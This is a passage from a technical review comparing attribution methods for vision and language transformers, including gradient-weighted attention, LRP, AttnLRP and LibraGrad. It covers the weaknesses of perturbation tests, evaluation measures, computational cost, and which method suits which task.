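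The team seems to have treated the baselines carefully. They looked for the best layer for Grad-CAM and tried the method with and without the CLS token. For SigLIP, which pools its tokens in an unusual way, they adapted gradient-weighted attention using the decoder rules that Chefer and colleagues wrote for DETR.

In its supplement, *LeGrad* also argues that its method shares the principles of LRP without the complexity, and that averaging over all layers "implicitly" takes care of conservation. That is hard to accept, because nothing in the formula makes the scores add up to the class score, and none of them can be negative. The method measures sensitivity, so a patch with no attention can still get a high score if the gradient is large. The evidence for the method is its test results, and the older LRP-based method of Chefer and colleagues did better on one measure in FunnyBirds, a test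 in which researchers can remove the parts of computer-drawn birds one by one. That measure checks whether the parts an explanation marks as important are enough for the prediction. The older method scored 0.92 and *LeGrad* 0.83, although *LeGrad* led on four of the six measures.

Its ImageNet comparisons don't include full LRP, and this leaves a gap between the two lines of research:

| Study | Gradient-weighted attention | Transformer attribution | Full LRP |
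|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Achtibat and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Arras and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Bakish and colleagues (main results) | no | no | yes |
| *LeGrad* (ImageNet tests) | yes | yes | no |

AttnLRP and the gradient-only method have each beaten gradient-weighted attention on ViT-B, but we can't rank them against each other because one study tracked the class score while removing single pixels and the other tracked accuracy. A direct test could run both methods on the same network and average AttnLRP's pixel scores over each patch, which would remove its advantage of finer resolution. The language models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and the ranking of the methods already changes between GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, so it might change again on newer models.

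### Repairing the gradient

LibraGrad differs from both approaches by correcting the gradient itself. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as pruning some of the paths along which the gradient flows backward and rescaling others. These operations sound very much like those in current LRP, which cuts a backward path when it treats an attention weight or a standard deviation as a constant, and rescales one when it gives each factor of a product half of the relevance.

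The researchers used LibraGrad to find circuits, which are small sets of internal features that account for a prediction. They kept only the selected features, replaced the others with typical values and measured how much of the class score remained. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the correction raised this share from 74.2% to 94.1% for an ordinary ViT, from 64.1% to 85.1% for DINOv2 and from 52.2% to 82.3% for CLIP. (The last two are Vision Transformers with other kinds of training.)

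This experiment ranked internal features rather than image patches, so it doesn't compare LibraGrad with gradient-weighted attention or AttnLRP. But it shows how much a noisy gradient can worsen the ranking in a Vision Transformer, and how much correcting the gradient can improve it without changing the rest of the method. Gradient-weighted attention used the uncorrected gradient in every comparison with full LRP described here.

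## Can perturbation tests decide between the two?

Perturbation tests can distinguish a good attribution from a poor one, but most of the gaps in the dispute over LRP are smaller than the differences caused by changing how the test removes tokens. On ViT, taking LRP out of the head weighting changed the AUC by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Half a point means the network classifies 5 more photographs per 1,000 correctly, averaged over the removal steps, or about 250 of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. With that many photographs, such a gap can easily exceed the sampling error. That would only show that other photographs would give a similar result under the same settings, not that one explanation is closer to how the network decides.

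### Inputs unlike anything in training

If a third of the patches in a photograph are blacked out, a classifier trained on whole photographs may fail because the image looks strange, not because it lost the evidence it relied on. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) showed this with random masks in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They deleted or blurred random pixels, or replaced them with the average color, and left most of the content visible. ResNet and ViT still changed their predictions, sometimes to unrelated classes. When they masked photographs according to real attributions, some predictions changed to "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

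Two of these three researchers had relied on perturbation tests in 2021. In their later work, the three found that the curves for real attributions often lay close to the curve for a random order. In deletion tests, this happened on all four of their networks, including ViT-B.

If the unusual inputs that removal creates lower accuracy regardless of removal order, the curves move closer together and a real difference between two methods looks smaller. A near-tie between the versions with and without LRP is then weaker evidence that they are equally good.

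The damage can also differ between methods. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave every pixel a random score and found that this map did about as well as Transformer attribution on the usual tests, or better. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 results on ViT, where the two AUCs of Transformer attribution were 37 points apart, since a random order would give two equal AUCs. The likely reason is that removing 30% of the pixels at random makes holes in every patch of the picture, while removing 30% of the patches leaves the others intact.

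This matters little for the choice between $R^A$ and $A$ in the head weighting, because both versions score whole patches and the damage should be about the same for each. But AttnLRP scores single pixels, so part of its lead over gradient-weighted attention in positive perturbation on ViT-B may come from scattered holes. They can't explain the whole lead, because AttnLRP also did better in negative perturbation, where such damage lowers a method's score.

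### What takes the place of a removed token

For images, researchers have to choose whether to replace pixels with black, a blur, an average color or something else. For text, they can delete a word or replace it with an unknown-word marker. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" leaves a natural phrase with the opposite meaning, while the marker shows that a word is missing.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of this choice of replacement on a Vision Transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. "Black" and "white" were constant values outside the range of the test scans. The third replacement was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and stops the network from attending to the removed patches. The table shows the area under the network's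 confidence curve in positive perturbation, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is related to gradient-weighted attention and also brings gradients into rollout.

| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
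| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The best method beats a random order by 0.009 when the test blacks out parts of the image, and by 0.176 when it uses attention masking. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse than a random order in the first test but much better in the second.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed parts of the image. The evidence is weak for the top two methods, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row. The change in the methods' distance from a random order is more convincing, although this "black" was an extreme case and the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Attention masking seems the best of the four, but the network still receives an incomplete image, which it may never have been trained on.

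### Removing from the top or from the bottom

The positive and negative tests can disagree, because an attribution can get the top of the ranking right and the bottom wrong.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) found such a split between two attribution methods for Vision Transformers. On ImageNet, AGCAM was slightly better in positive perturbation (0.161 against 0.165), and BiCAM was better in negative perturbation (0.548 against 0.530). BiCAM ranks first on the combined score, which is the negative area minus the positive area. The paper averages over five random seeds and uses a paired statistical test, which is more than most such studies do, but the claim that BiCAM is better holds only for the combined score.

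In a more extreme case, Wu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was the best of ten methods on three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first, and the worst on a measure that removes the least relevant first. This held on all three of their image datasets. Scattered damage would explain it, because it makes the network fail quickly in both kinds of test, and quick failure counts as good when the most relevant pixels go first and bad when the least relevant do. The difference between the two areas cancels much of this effect, so it is a safer summary than either area alone. By that measure, taking LRP out of the head weighting hardly changed the 2021 result on ViT.

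### Two maps with the same AUC

An AUC depends only on the order of the tokens, so it can miss a real difference between two sets of scores. Here is an example with invented numbers. The first row shows how far the network's confidence falls when one removes that word alone, and the other two rows are the scores from two attributions:

| | "superb" | "film" | "little" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
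| Drop in confidence | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Map 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Map 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both maps rank the words in the same order, so they have the same AUC in any perturbation test. But someone who read map 2 would wrongly think that "film" mattered almost as much as "superb".

Wu and colleagues proposed a measure called SaCo that takes the size of the scores into account. They sort the pixels by score, divide them into $K$ groups of equal size and replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest of the picture intact. For each pair of groups, the one with the higher total score $s$ should cause the larger drop in confidence:

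$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)},$$

where group 1 has the highest score. The sign is plus if group $i$ caused at least as large a drop as group $j$, and minus otherwise. $F$ lies between −1 and 1, and a random map gets about zero.

If each word in the example is a group, both maps make one mistake, ranking "film" above "little". The two words' scores differ by 0.02 in map 1, where $F$ is 0.98, and by 0.26 in map 2, where $F$ is 0.55. However, SaCo uses the sizes of the scores only to weight ranking mistakes, so both maps would get a perfect 1 if they ranked all four words correctly. A high SaCo score therefore does not mean that a token with twice the score has twice the effect.

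Wu and colleagues ran SaCo on ImageNet with ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B and included both methods of Chefer and colleagues. These are the averages over the three networks:

| Number of groups | Rollout | Transformer attribution | Gradient-weighted attention | LRP of Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.337 | 0.568 | 0.604 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.390 | 0.456 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.196 | 0.291 | 0.365 | −0.020 |

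The version without LRP does better in every row. On these networks the two versions differ only in LRP, so this further supports dropping it from the head weighting, using a measure that works differently from an AUC. The gap is not trivial, since leaving out LRP accounts for 0.066 of the 0.211 gained by adding the gradient to rollout with ten groups. But unlike the usual tests, SaCo removes groups separately and uses the size of the scores, so we can't tell which of these differences makes LRP look worse. The averages also come without confidence intervals or results for each network.

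The last column, where full LRP does no better than chance, is harder to believe. Achtibat and colleagues had found that the same form of LRP matched gradient-weighted attention on ViT-B and did much better on ViT-L. If the LRP scores here were for single pixels, each group would be scattered across the image, and removing any group would do similar damage. That would push SaCo towards zero however good the scores were. Averaging the scores over each patch before forming the groups would show whether this is the reason. Wu and colleagues did not test AttnLRP.

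Other measures that use the size of the scores may not distinguish between methods at all. Faithfulness correlation measures whether the total score of a set of pixels correlates with the change in output when those pixels are removed. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), it was close to zero throughout a comparison of attribution methods on eight networks, including ViT-B.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* checks whether tokens with positive scores support the prediction and tokens with negative scores oppose it. Gradient-weighted attention has no negative scores, so even if it ranks tokens well, it can't mark any of them as opposing the prediction.

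### When the question stays intact

The tests on VisualBERT and LXMERT leave one input intact, so a model may answer "yes" to "Is the tub white?" even without the picture. If "yes" is correct, removing image regions doesn't change the result, and the question adds the same amount to every method's AUC. If a model could answer half its questions this way, a one-point difference between methods on the other half would shrink to half a point overall.

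An ablation by Chefer and colleagues shows that perturbation tests on LXMERT's image regions leave little room to separate methods. When they removed the running table that collects relevance from earlier layers, the AUC was 60.41 in negative perturbation and 60.40 in positive perturbation, no better than a random order. The complete method reached 63.24 in negative perturbation, only 2.83 points higher. Removing LRP improved the score in this test by 0.83 points, almost 30% of that range. For words in positive perturbation, the range is 20 points, and removing LRP improved the score by 0.07.

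A simple remedy would be to leave out questions the model answers correctly without the picture. Tests of this kind still lack common standards. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), Kibria, Lafond and Arslan reviewed research up to early 2024 on explaining multimodal attention models. They found that its evaluation methods were largely unsystematic and took too little account of the differences between kinds of input.

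### Training on incomplete inputs

One way to make perturbed inputs familiar to a network is to train it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) does this with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels held useful information.

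ROAR repeats the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. Comparing two methods at nine shares would take 90 training runs. A retrained network may also use evidence that the original one ignored, so ROAR results reflect the information in the pixels more than the original network's behavior.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, have a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Gradient-weighted attention gives a smooth map when its patch scores are enlarged to the size of the image, so ROAR could favour it over full, pixel-level LRP even if the two were equally faithful to the network. The bias should matter less for the choice between $R^A$ and $A$, since both give patch-level maps.

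Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the bird test in *FunnyBirds*, which *LeGrad* also used. The test has 50 invented species with removable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so a test image of a bird without a beak is similar to images used in training.

Hesse and colleagues compared each part's score with the drop in the class output after removing that part. On a scale where 0.5 means no rank correlation and 1 a perfect one, Transformer attribution scored 0.74 on ViT-B and plain rollout 0.76. That gap means little, because when they trained ViT-B a second time, the same measure moved by 0.031 for one method and 0.017 for another. Transformer attribution scored much higher overall, 0.86 against 0.52, mostly because rollout can't explain one class rather than another and scored zero on that.

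The FunnyBirds comparison did not include gradient-weighted attention. Adding it would be easy, since the pictures and code are public. But two similar maps may well rank the five large bird parts in the same order, and FunnyBirds would then show a tie even if the maps differed in detail.

### Painting in another object

Cohen and colleagues replace the highest-ranked patches with realistic content. They use an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint those patches to match the class the network ranked second for the photograph. If the network ranked "dog" first and "cat" second, the attribution succeeds only if the network predicts "cat" after the repainting. A switch to any other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", counts as a failure.

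They report that this separates real attributions from random ones much better than deletion or blurring does, and that its rankings agree more closely with people's preferences. The agreement with people is weaker support than it may seem, because people may prefer a map that covers the object even when the network relied on the background. The score also depends partly on the method under test, because each success is weighted by where that method finds evidence for the new class. Their ViT test includes Transformer attribution but not gradient-weighted attention, so it doesn't settle whether LRP is needed.

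### Why perturbation tests are still useful

Perturbation tests remove a token and run the network again, so they need no human labels. They at least measure something about the network itself, unlike comparisons with object outlines or passages that people have marked.

Large gaps between methods also tend to persist when the test settings change. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were the top two of five methods with all four of Poolpol and colleagues' replacements, though their order varied (this counts two nearly identical versions of one method as one). On ViT, adding the gradient to rollout improved the 2021 AUCs, the scores in AttnLRP's tests and SaCo. But using LRP to weight the heads improves results in some tests and worsens them in others.

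Perturbation tests can also help explain why Gradient Attention Rollout scores much better than plain rollout. Poolpol and colleagues made a version of Gradient Attention Rollout that didn't depend on the class, by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over all classes. Its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, close to plain rollout's 0.413. Most of the advantage over plain rollout therefore seems to come from making the map specific to the class being explained.

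Perturbation tests don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three common faithfulness measures, including deletion and insertion, poorly predicted how useful attributions were in practice.

### A test that could settle the question

To test whether the head weighting needs LRP, one program should compute the gradients, the attention maps $A$ and the relevance scores $R^A$, then pass either $A$ or $R^A$ to the same remaining code. A third version should use $R^A$ scaled up to the magnitude of $A$.

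The test should use several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean and blurred replacements on two versions of ViT-B, so the result depends less on any one of them. But an average can hide disagreement between replacements, so it would be better to report each one separately. It would also be better to add attention masking. The test should include removal in both directions, most relevant first and least relevant first, and use a random order of whole patches as a baseline. SaCo could be computed on the same maps.

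Confidence intervals should be for the average difference between the two versions on the same images. If this difference has a standard deviation of 10 AUC points across images, the 95% interval for 116 images, the number in the MRI study, would extend 1.8 points either way. That is far too wide to detect a gap of half a point, which would take about 1,540 images. With 50,000 images, the interval would extend only 0.09 points either way.

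Testing more images can't make up for testing too few networks. If the effect of LRP varied between networks with a standard deviation of one point, the average over three networks would have a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.5 points. Narrowing this to half a point either way would take about 18 networks. They should differ in size, training and type of input, since results from ViT-B alone would be weak evidence about BERT.

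Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter. If they chose half a point and the whole interval lay between −0.5 and 0.5, they could call LRP unnecessary for head weighting. An interval from −2 to 2 would leave the question open, even though it includes zero. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart using the 2021 averages, which have no intervals.

Existing scores can't simply be pooled instead. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on visual explanation, including both 2021 methods. They found that protocols varied too much for a general comparison, so they compared scores only where the protocols were shared or clearly labelled.

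Testing full LRP would take a longer series of versions, because it differs from gradient-weighted attention in more than one way. One could start from gradient-weighted attention, correct the gradient, then remove the clamp, and finally replace rollout with propagation to the input, using patch-level relevance scores throughout. A rise in the perturbation score at any step would show that the part of full LRP added there is useful.

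## What does each method cost, and what can each explain?

Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP in 2021 partly because their version took a lot of work to implement. Newer versions of LRP need only a few changes to a model's code and run about as fast as gradient-weighted attention. These versions can also show evidence against a class and the contribution of a single neuron, which gradient-weighted attention can't. Gradient-weighted attention is still more convenient for models that combine images and text, because it comes with rules for them.

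### How much code each method needs

According to Chefer and colleagues, gradient-weighted attention needs only "a few simple hooks". A hook is a small function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the network runs. These hooks save each attention map during the forward pass and its gradient during the backward pass. A short calculation then turns the maps and gradients into scores, and the model's code stays unchanged.

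Transformer attribution, their first method, needs an LRP rule for every layer that relevance passes through, including linear layers, activation functions and skip connections. Its code includes rewritten versions of ViT and BERT, and users have to rewrite the layers of any other model they want to explain. In their notes on the code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they direct users to gradient-weighted attention as "faster, more general" but give no running times. They also claim to "prove" that the earlier results still hold, though their evidence is a set of perturbation tests.

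A year later, Ali and colleagues reduced LRP to Gradient × Input with two detached terms. This method needs no hooks on the attention maps and no multiplication across layers, so it may take even less code than gradient-weighted attention. Its one inconvenience is that it requires editing the model's code, which hooks do not.

AttnLRP's library, LXT, went back to using a rule for every layer, as the older LRP library Zennit does. Arras and colleagues then implemented their modified gradient in a library, LRPx, that changes only the non-linear layers. In early 2025, they promised to publish the code once their paper was accepted.

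The argument from complexity therefore applies to the 2021 version of LRP but not to these later versions. Choosing the rules is still difficult. A new kind of non-linear layer needs a suitable rule, as the routing layer in Mixtral did, and Vision Transformers also need a value for γ. Achtibat and colleagues call the search for good settings computationally demanding. Gradient-weighted attention needs no such choices in a pure self-attention model, but for co-attention the user has to match each attention module to the right update rule.

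LRP has a useful check for programming errors that gradient-weighted attention lacks. Arras and colleagues point out that with all the model's bias terms set to zero, the token scores should add up exactly to the output. A mistake that breaks this conservation then shows up immediately. The check works for LRP with constant attention weights, but less well for AttnLRP, because its softmax rule absorbs some relevance even without bias terms.

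Gradient-weighted attention can also have numerical problems. In the Wikipedia test on Llama 2, it produced invalid values for some texts. Achtibat and colleagues left those texts out of the evaluation and don't report how many there were.

### Running time

Ali and colleagues timed several methods on the film reviews in SST-2. These are the averages:

| Step | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.024 |
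| Attention rollout | 0.0004 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.017 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.016 |
| LRP, attention weights held constant | 0.014 |
| LRP, standard deviation also held constant | 0.012 |

The times for the explanations can't include the prediction itself, because rollout took only 0.0004 seconds even though it needs the attention maps from a full run of the network. With the prediction added, LRP takes 0.036 seconds, 10% less than the 0.040 seconds for gradient-weighted attention. LRP is also faster than plain Gradient × Input, because detaching a term removes part of the backward computation.

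A difference of four milliseconds will rarely matter, and Ali and colleagues don't report how much the times varied. But the result shows that LRP no longer has to be slow. Both methods need one forward pass, one backward pass and little other computation.

The choice of software affects speed more than the choice of method does. Arras and colleagues timed AttnLRP in two software packages, LRPx and LXT, on 1,000 sentences and two types of GPU. LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT on BERT base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. They did not time gradient-weighted attention.

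For a text of 1,000 tokens, each method takes the equivalent of two or three runs of the network, while removing tokens one at a time takes 1,000.

### Memory and fused attention

A backward pass uses results from the forward pass, so the computer normally has to store the activations of every layer. Checkpointing stores only some of them and recomputes the others when needed. With checkpointing, LRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report in a table that its memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers, but in their text they describe the growth as logarithmic.

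Even with checkpointing, LRP needed more memory than four 40 GB GPUs could provide for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes up 140 of the 160 GB. Removing tokens needs no backward pass, and it worked at the full length. Gradient-weighted attention needed computing resources in the same range as AttnLRP, so the paper's graph omits it. Using it instead of LRP therefore saves little or no computation at this scale.

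This benchmark required switching off FlashAttention, a fused attention kernel. Ordinary attention code computes and stores the whole attention map, then multiplies it by the values. FlashAttention does the same calculation in small blocks and discards the weights as it goes, so the full map is never in memory.

The saving depends on the length of the input, because an attention map has one entry for every pair of tokens. A ViT-B with 197 tokens and 12 layers of 12 heads has about 5.6 million attention weights, which take up 22 MB at four bytes each. A language model with 4,096 tokens and 32 layers of 32 heads has about 17 billion, which take up 34 GB at two bytes each. Storing all their gradients takes up another 34 GB.

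The usual code for gradient-weighted attention doesn't work with a fused kernel, because the kernel never stores the attention map that the code's hook is meant to save. This hardly matters for ViT, where one can use ordinary attention instead, but it makes the method much less simple for long texts.

The LRP code of Achtibat and colleagues also needed the attention weights, and they list custom GPU kernels as future work. Judging by the formulas, however, LRP can probably work without storing these weights. One can hold them constant by detaching the queries and keys before they enter the fused kernel, so that the kernel's normal backward pass sends gradients only to the values. AttnLRP should also work, because its softmax rule is a plain gradient. It only requires halving the gradient at the head's output and then halving the gradients that reach the queries and keys, and both steps happen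 outside the kernel.

Gradient-weighted attention could avoid the problem differently. The gradient of an attention weight can be computed from the value vectors and the gradient at the head's output, so a program could rebuild the maps one layer at a time during the backward pass, update the CLS row and discard them. That would save the memory, but it requires much more than adding a few hooks. With fused kernels, LRP may well be easier to implement. These are deductions from the formulas, and the actual savings would need to be measured.

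### Evidence against a prediction

Ali and colleagues used signed relevance scores to look for bias in DistilBERT. They explained the difference between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" on film reviews, then collected the relevance of every personal name. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the result most strongly towards positive, and "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" towards negative. The team found no consistent difference between male and female names.

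Gradient-weighted attention can't produce such a list in one run because of the clamp. A name with a score near zero might be irrelevant or might count against the label.

One could run the method once for each label and subtract the scores. In the earlier example with two heads, tokens *a* and *b* scored 0.13 and 0.05 for one label and 0 and 0.14 for its opposite. Subtracting gives 0.13 and −0.09, the same scores as the method without the clamp. In a single layer, subtraction always gives the unclamped scores if the two class scores are exact opposites. In a deeper network, the multiplication across layers mixes the terms, so the result would need testing. The second label also requires another backward pass.

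LRP can explain the difference between two classes in one run. For a given input, its rules pass on relevance in fixed proportions, so the scores for the difference equal the difference between the two classes' separate scores. For the same reason, LRP can explain an answer of several tokens with a single backward pass that starts from several positions at once. Achtibat and colleagues explained Mixtral's answer "Ibn Sina" this way, adding up the scores for all of its tokens.

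Signed scores also require careful interpretation. In their subject-verb test, Arras and colleagues checked whether the subject had a positive score and every other token had a score of zero or below. AttnLRP gave the expected sign to only 33% to 41% of tokens, while random signs were right for 50%. They concluded that the test rested on a bad assumption. Other words in a sentence can also support the correct verb form, so a positive score alone doesn't identify the decisive word.

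Negative scores may still be informative when a model has to choose between similar facts. Flan-T5 correctly answered 182 million when asked how many tons of dust blow out of the Sahara each year. Both AttnLRP and Ali and colleagues' version of LRP gave the most relevance to the token "18" and a mixture of positive and negative relevance to other numbers in the passage, such as 27.7 and 132. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the model was contrasting these numbers with the right one, but they haven't tested this.

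### Feed-forward layers and single neurons

In gradient-weighted attention, the feed-forward blocks influence the gradients but get no scores of their own. LRP has to pass relevance through these blocks to reach the input, so it gives every neuron a score along the way.

Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified neuron 3948 in layer 17 as especially relevant. To find out what this neuron does, they searched summaries of Wikipedia articles for the sentences that activated it most, and found mentions of cold. They also found that its output makes words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing" more likely.

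They then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified a neuron that AttnLRP had found relevant to "sweets" in another prompt. The model now wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". When they instead amplified a neuron associated with dryness, the answer changed to "desert".

These interventions show that the neurons affect the output in the expected direction. They are weaker evidence that AttnLRP ranks neurons correctly, because a strongly amplified neuron could change the answer even if it had hardly mattered before. A better test would only switch neurons off, in order of relevance, and compare the effect with that of other rankings.

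Plain gradients can also score single neurons, as Arras and colleagues note in their overview of the methods. LRP's advantage over plain gradients depends on whether its corrections make the scores more accurate. Of the two versions of LRP, only AttnLRP can also score the queries and keys. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) chose AttnLRP for their time-series study, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, partly because it covers both the attention and the feed-forward paths.

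### Finer heatmaps and models with two inputs

For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph split into 16 × 16 pixel patches, gradient-weighted attention gives 196 patch scores, while LRP can score all 50,176 pixels. Achtibat and colleagues criticize the checkerboard patterns in patch-level heatmaps, but 196 scores are often enough to see which object the classifier relied on. Pixel scores are more useful for small details, if γ keeps noise low. For text, both methods can give one score per token.

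With either method, each additional class takes another backward pass, but the network doesn't have to repeat the prediction if it keeps the activations.

LRP handles co-attention without the separate tables that gradient-weighted attention keeps for text and images, because it follows the values back to whichever sequence they came from. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to the co-attention in Flan-T5, where both sequences are text, but they tested no image-text model. LRP should work on LXMERT in principle, but a user would have to find suitable rules for the image part and check the results.

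### Which method for which task

For signed token scores, the table lists two versions of LRP, because the better one depends on the model.

| Task | Method | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick heatmap for a vision or image-text model | Gradient-weighted attention | Needs only hooks, has no γ to tune and includes rules for co-attention | Chefer and colleagues |
| Signed token scores for a language model | AttnLRP, or LRP with constant attention weights | Keeps negative evidence and takes one backward pass | Arras and colleagues; Ali and colleagues |
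| Tracing relevance to internal units | AttnLRP | Scores single neurons as well as queries and keys | Achtibat and colleagues |
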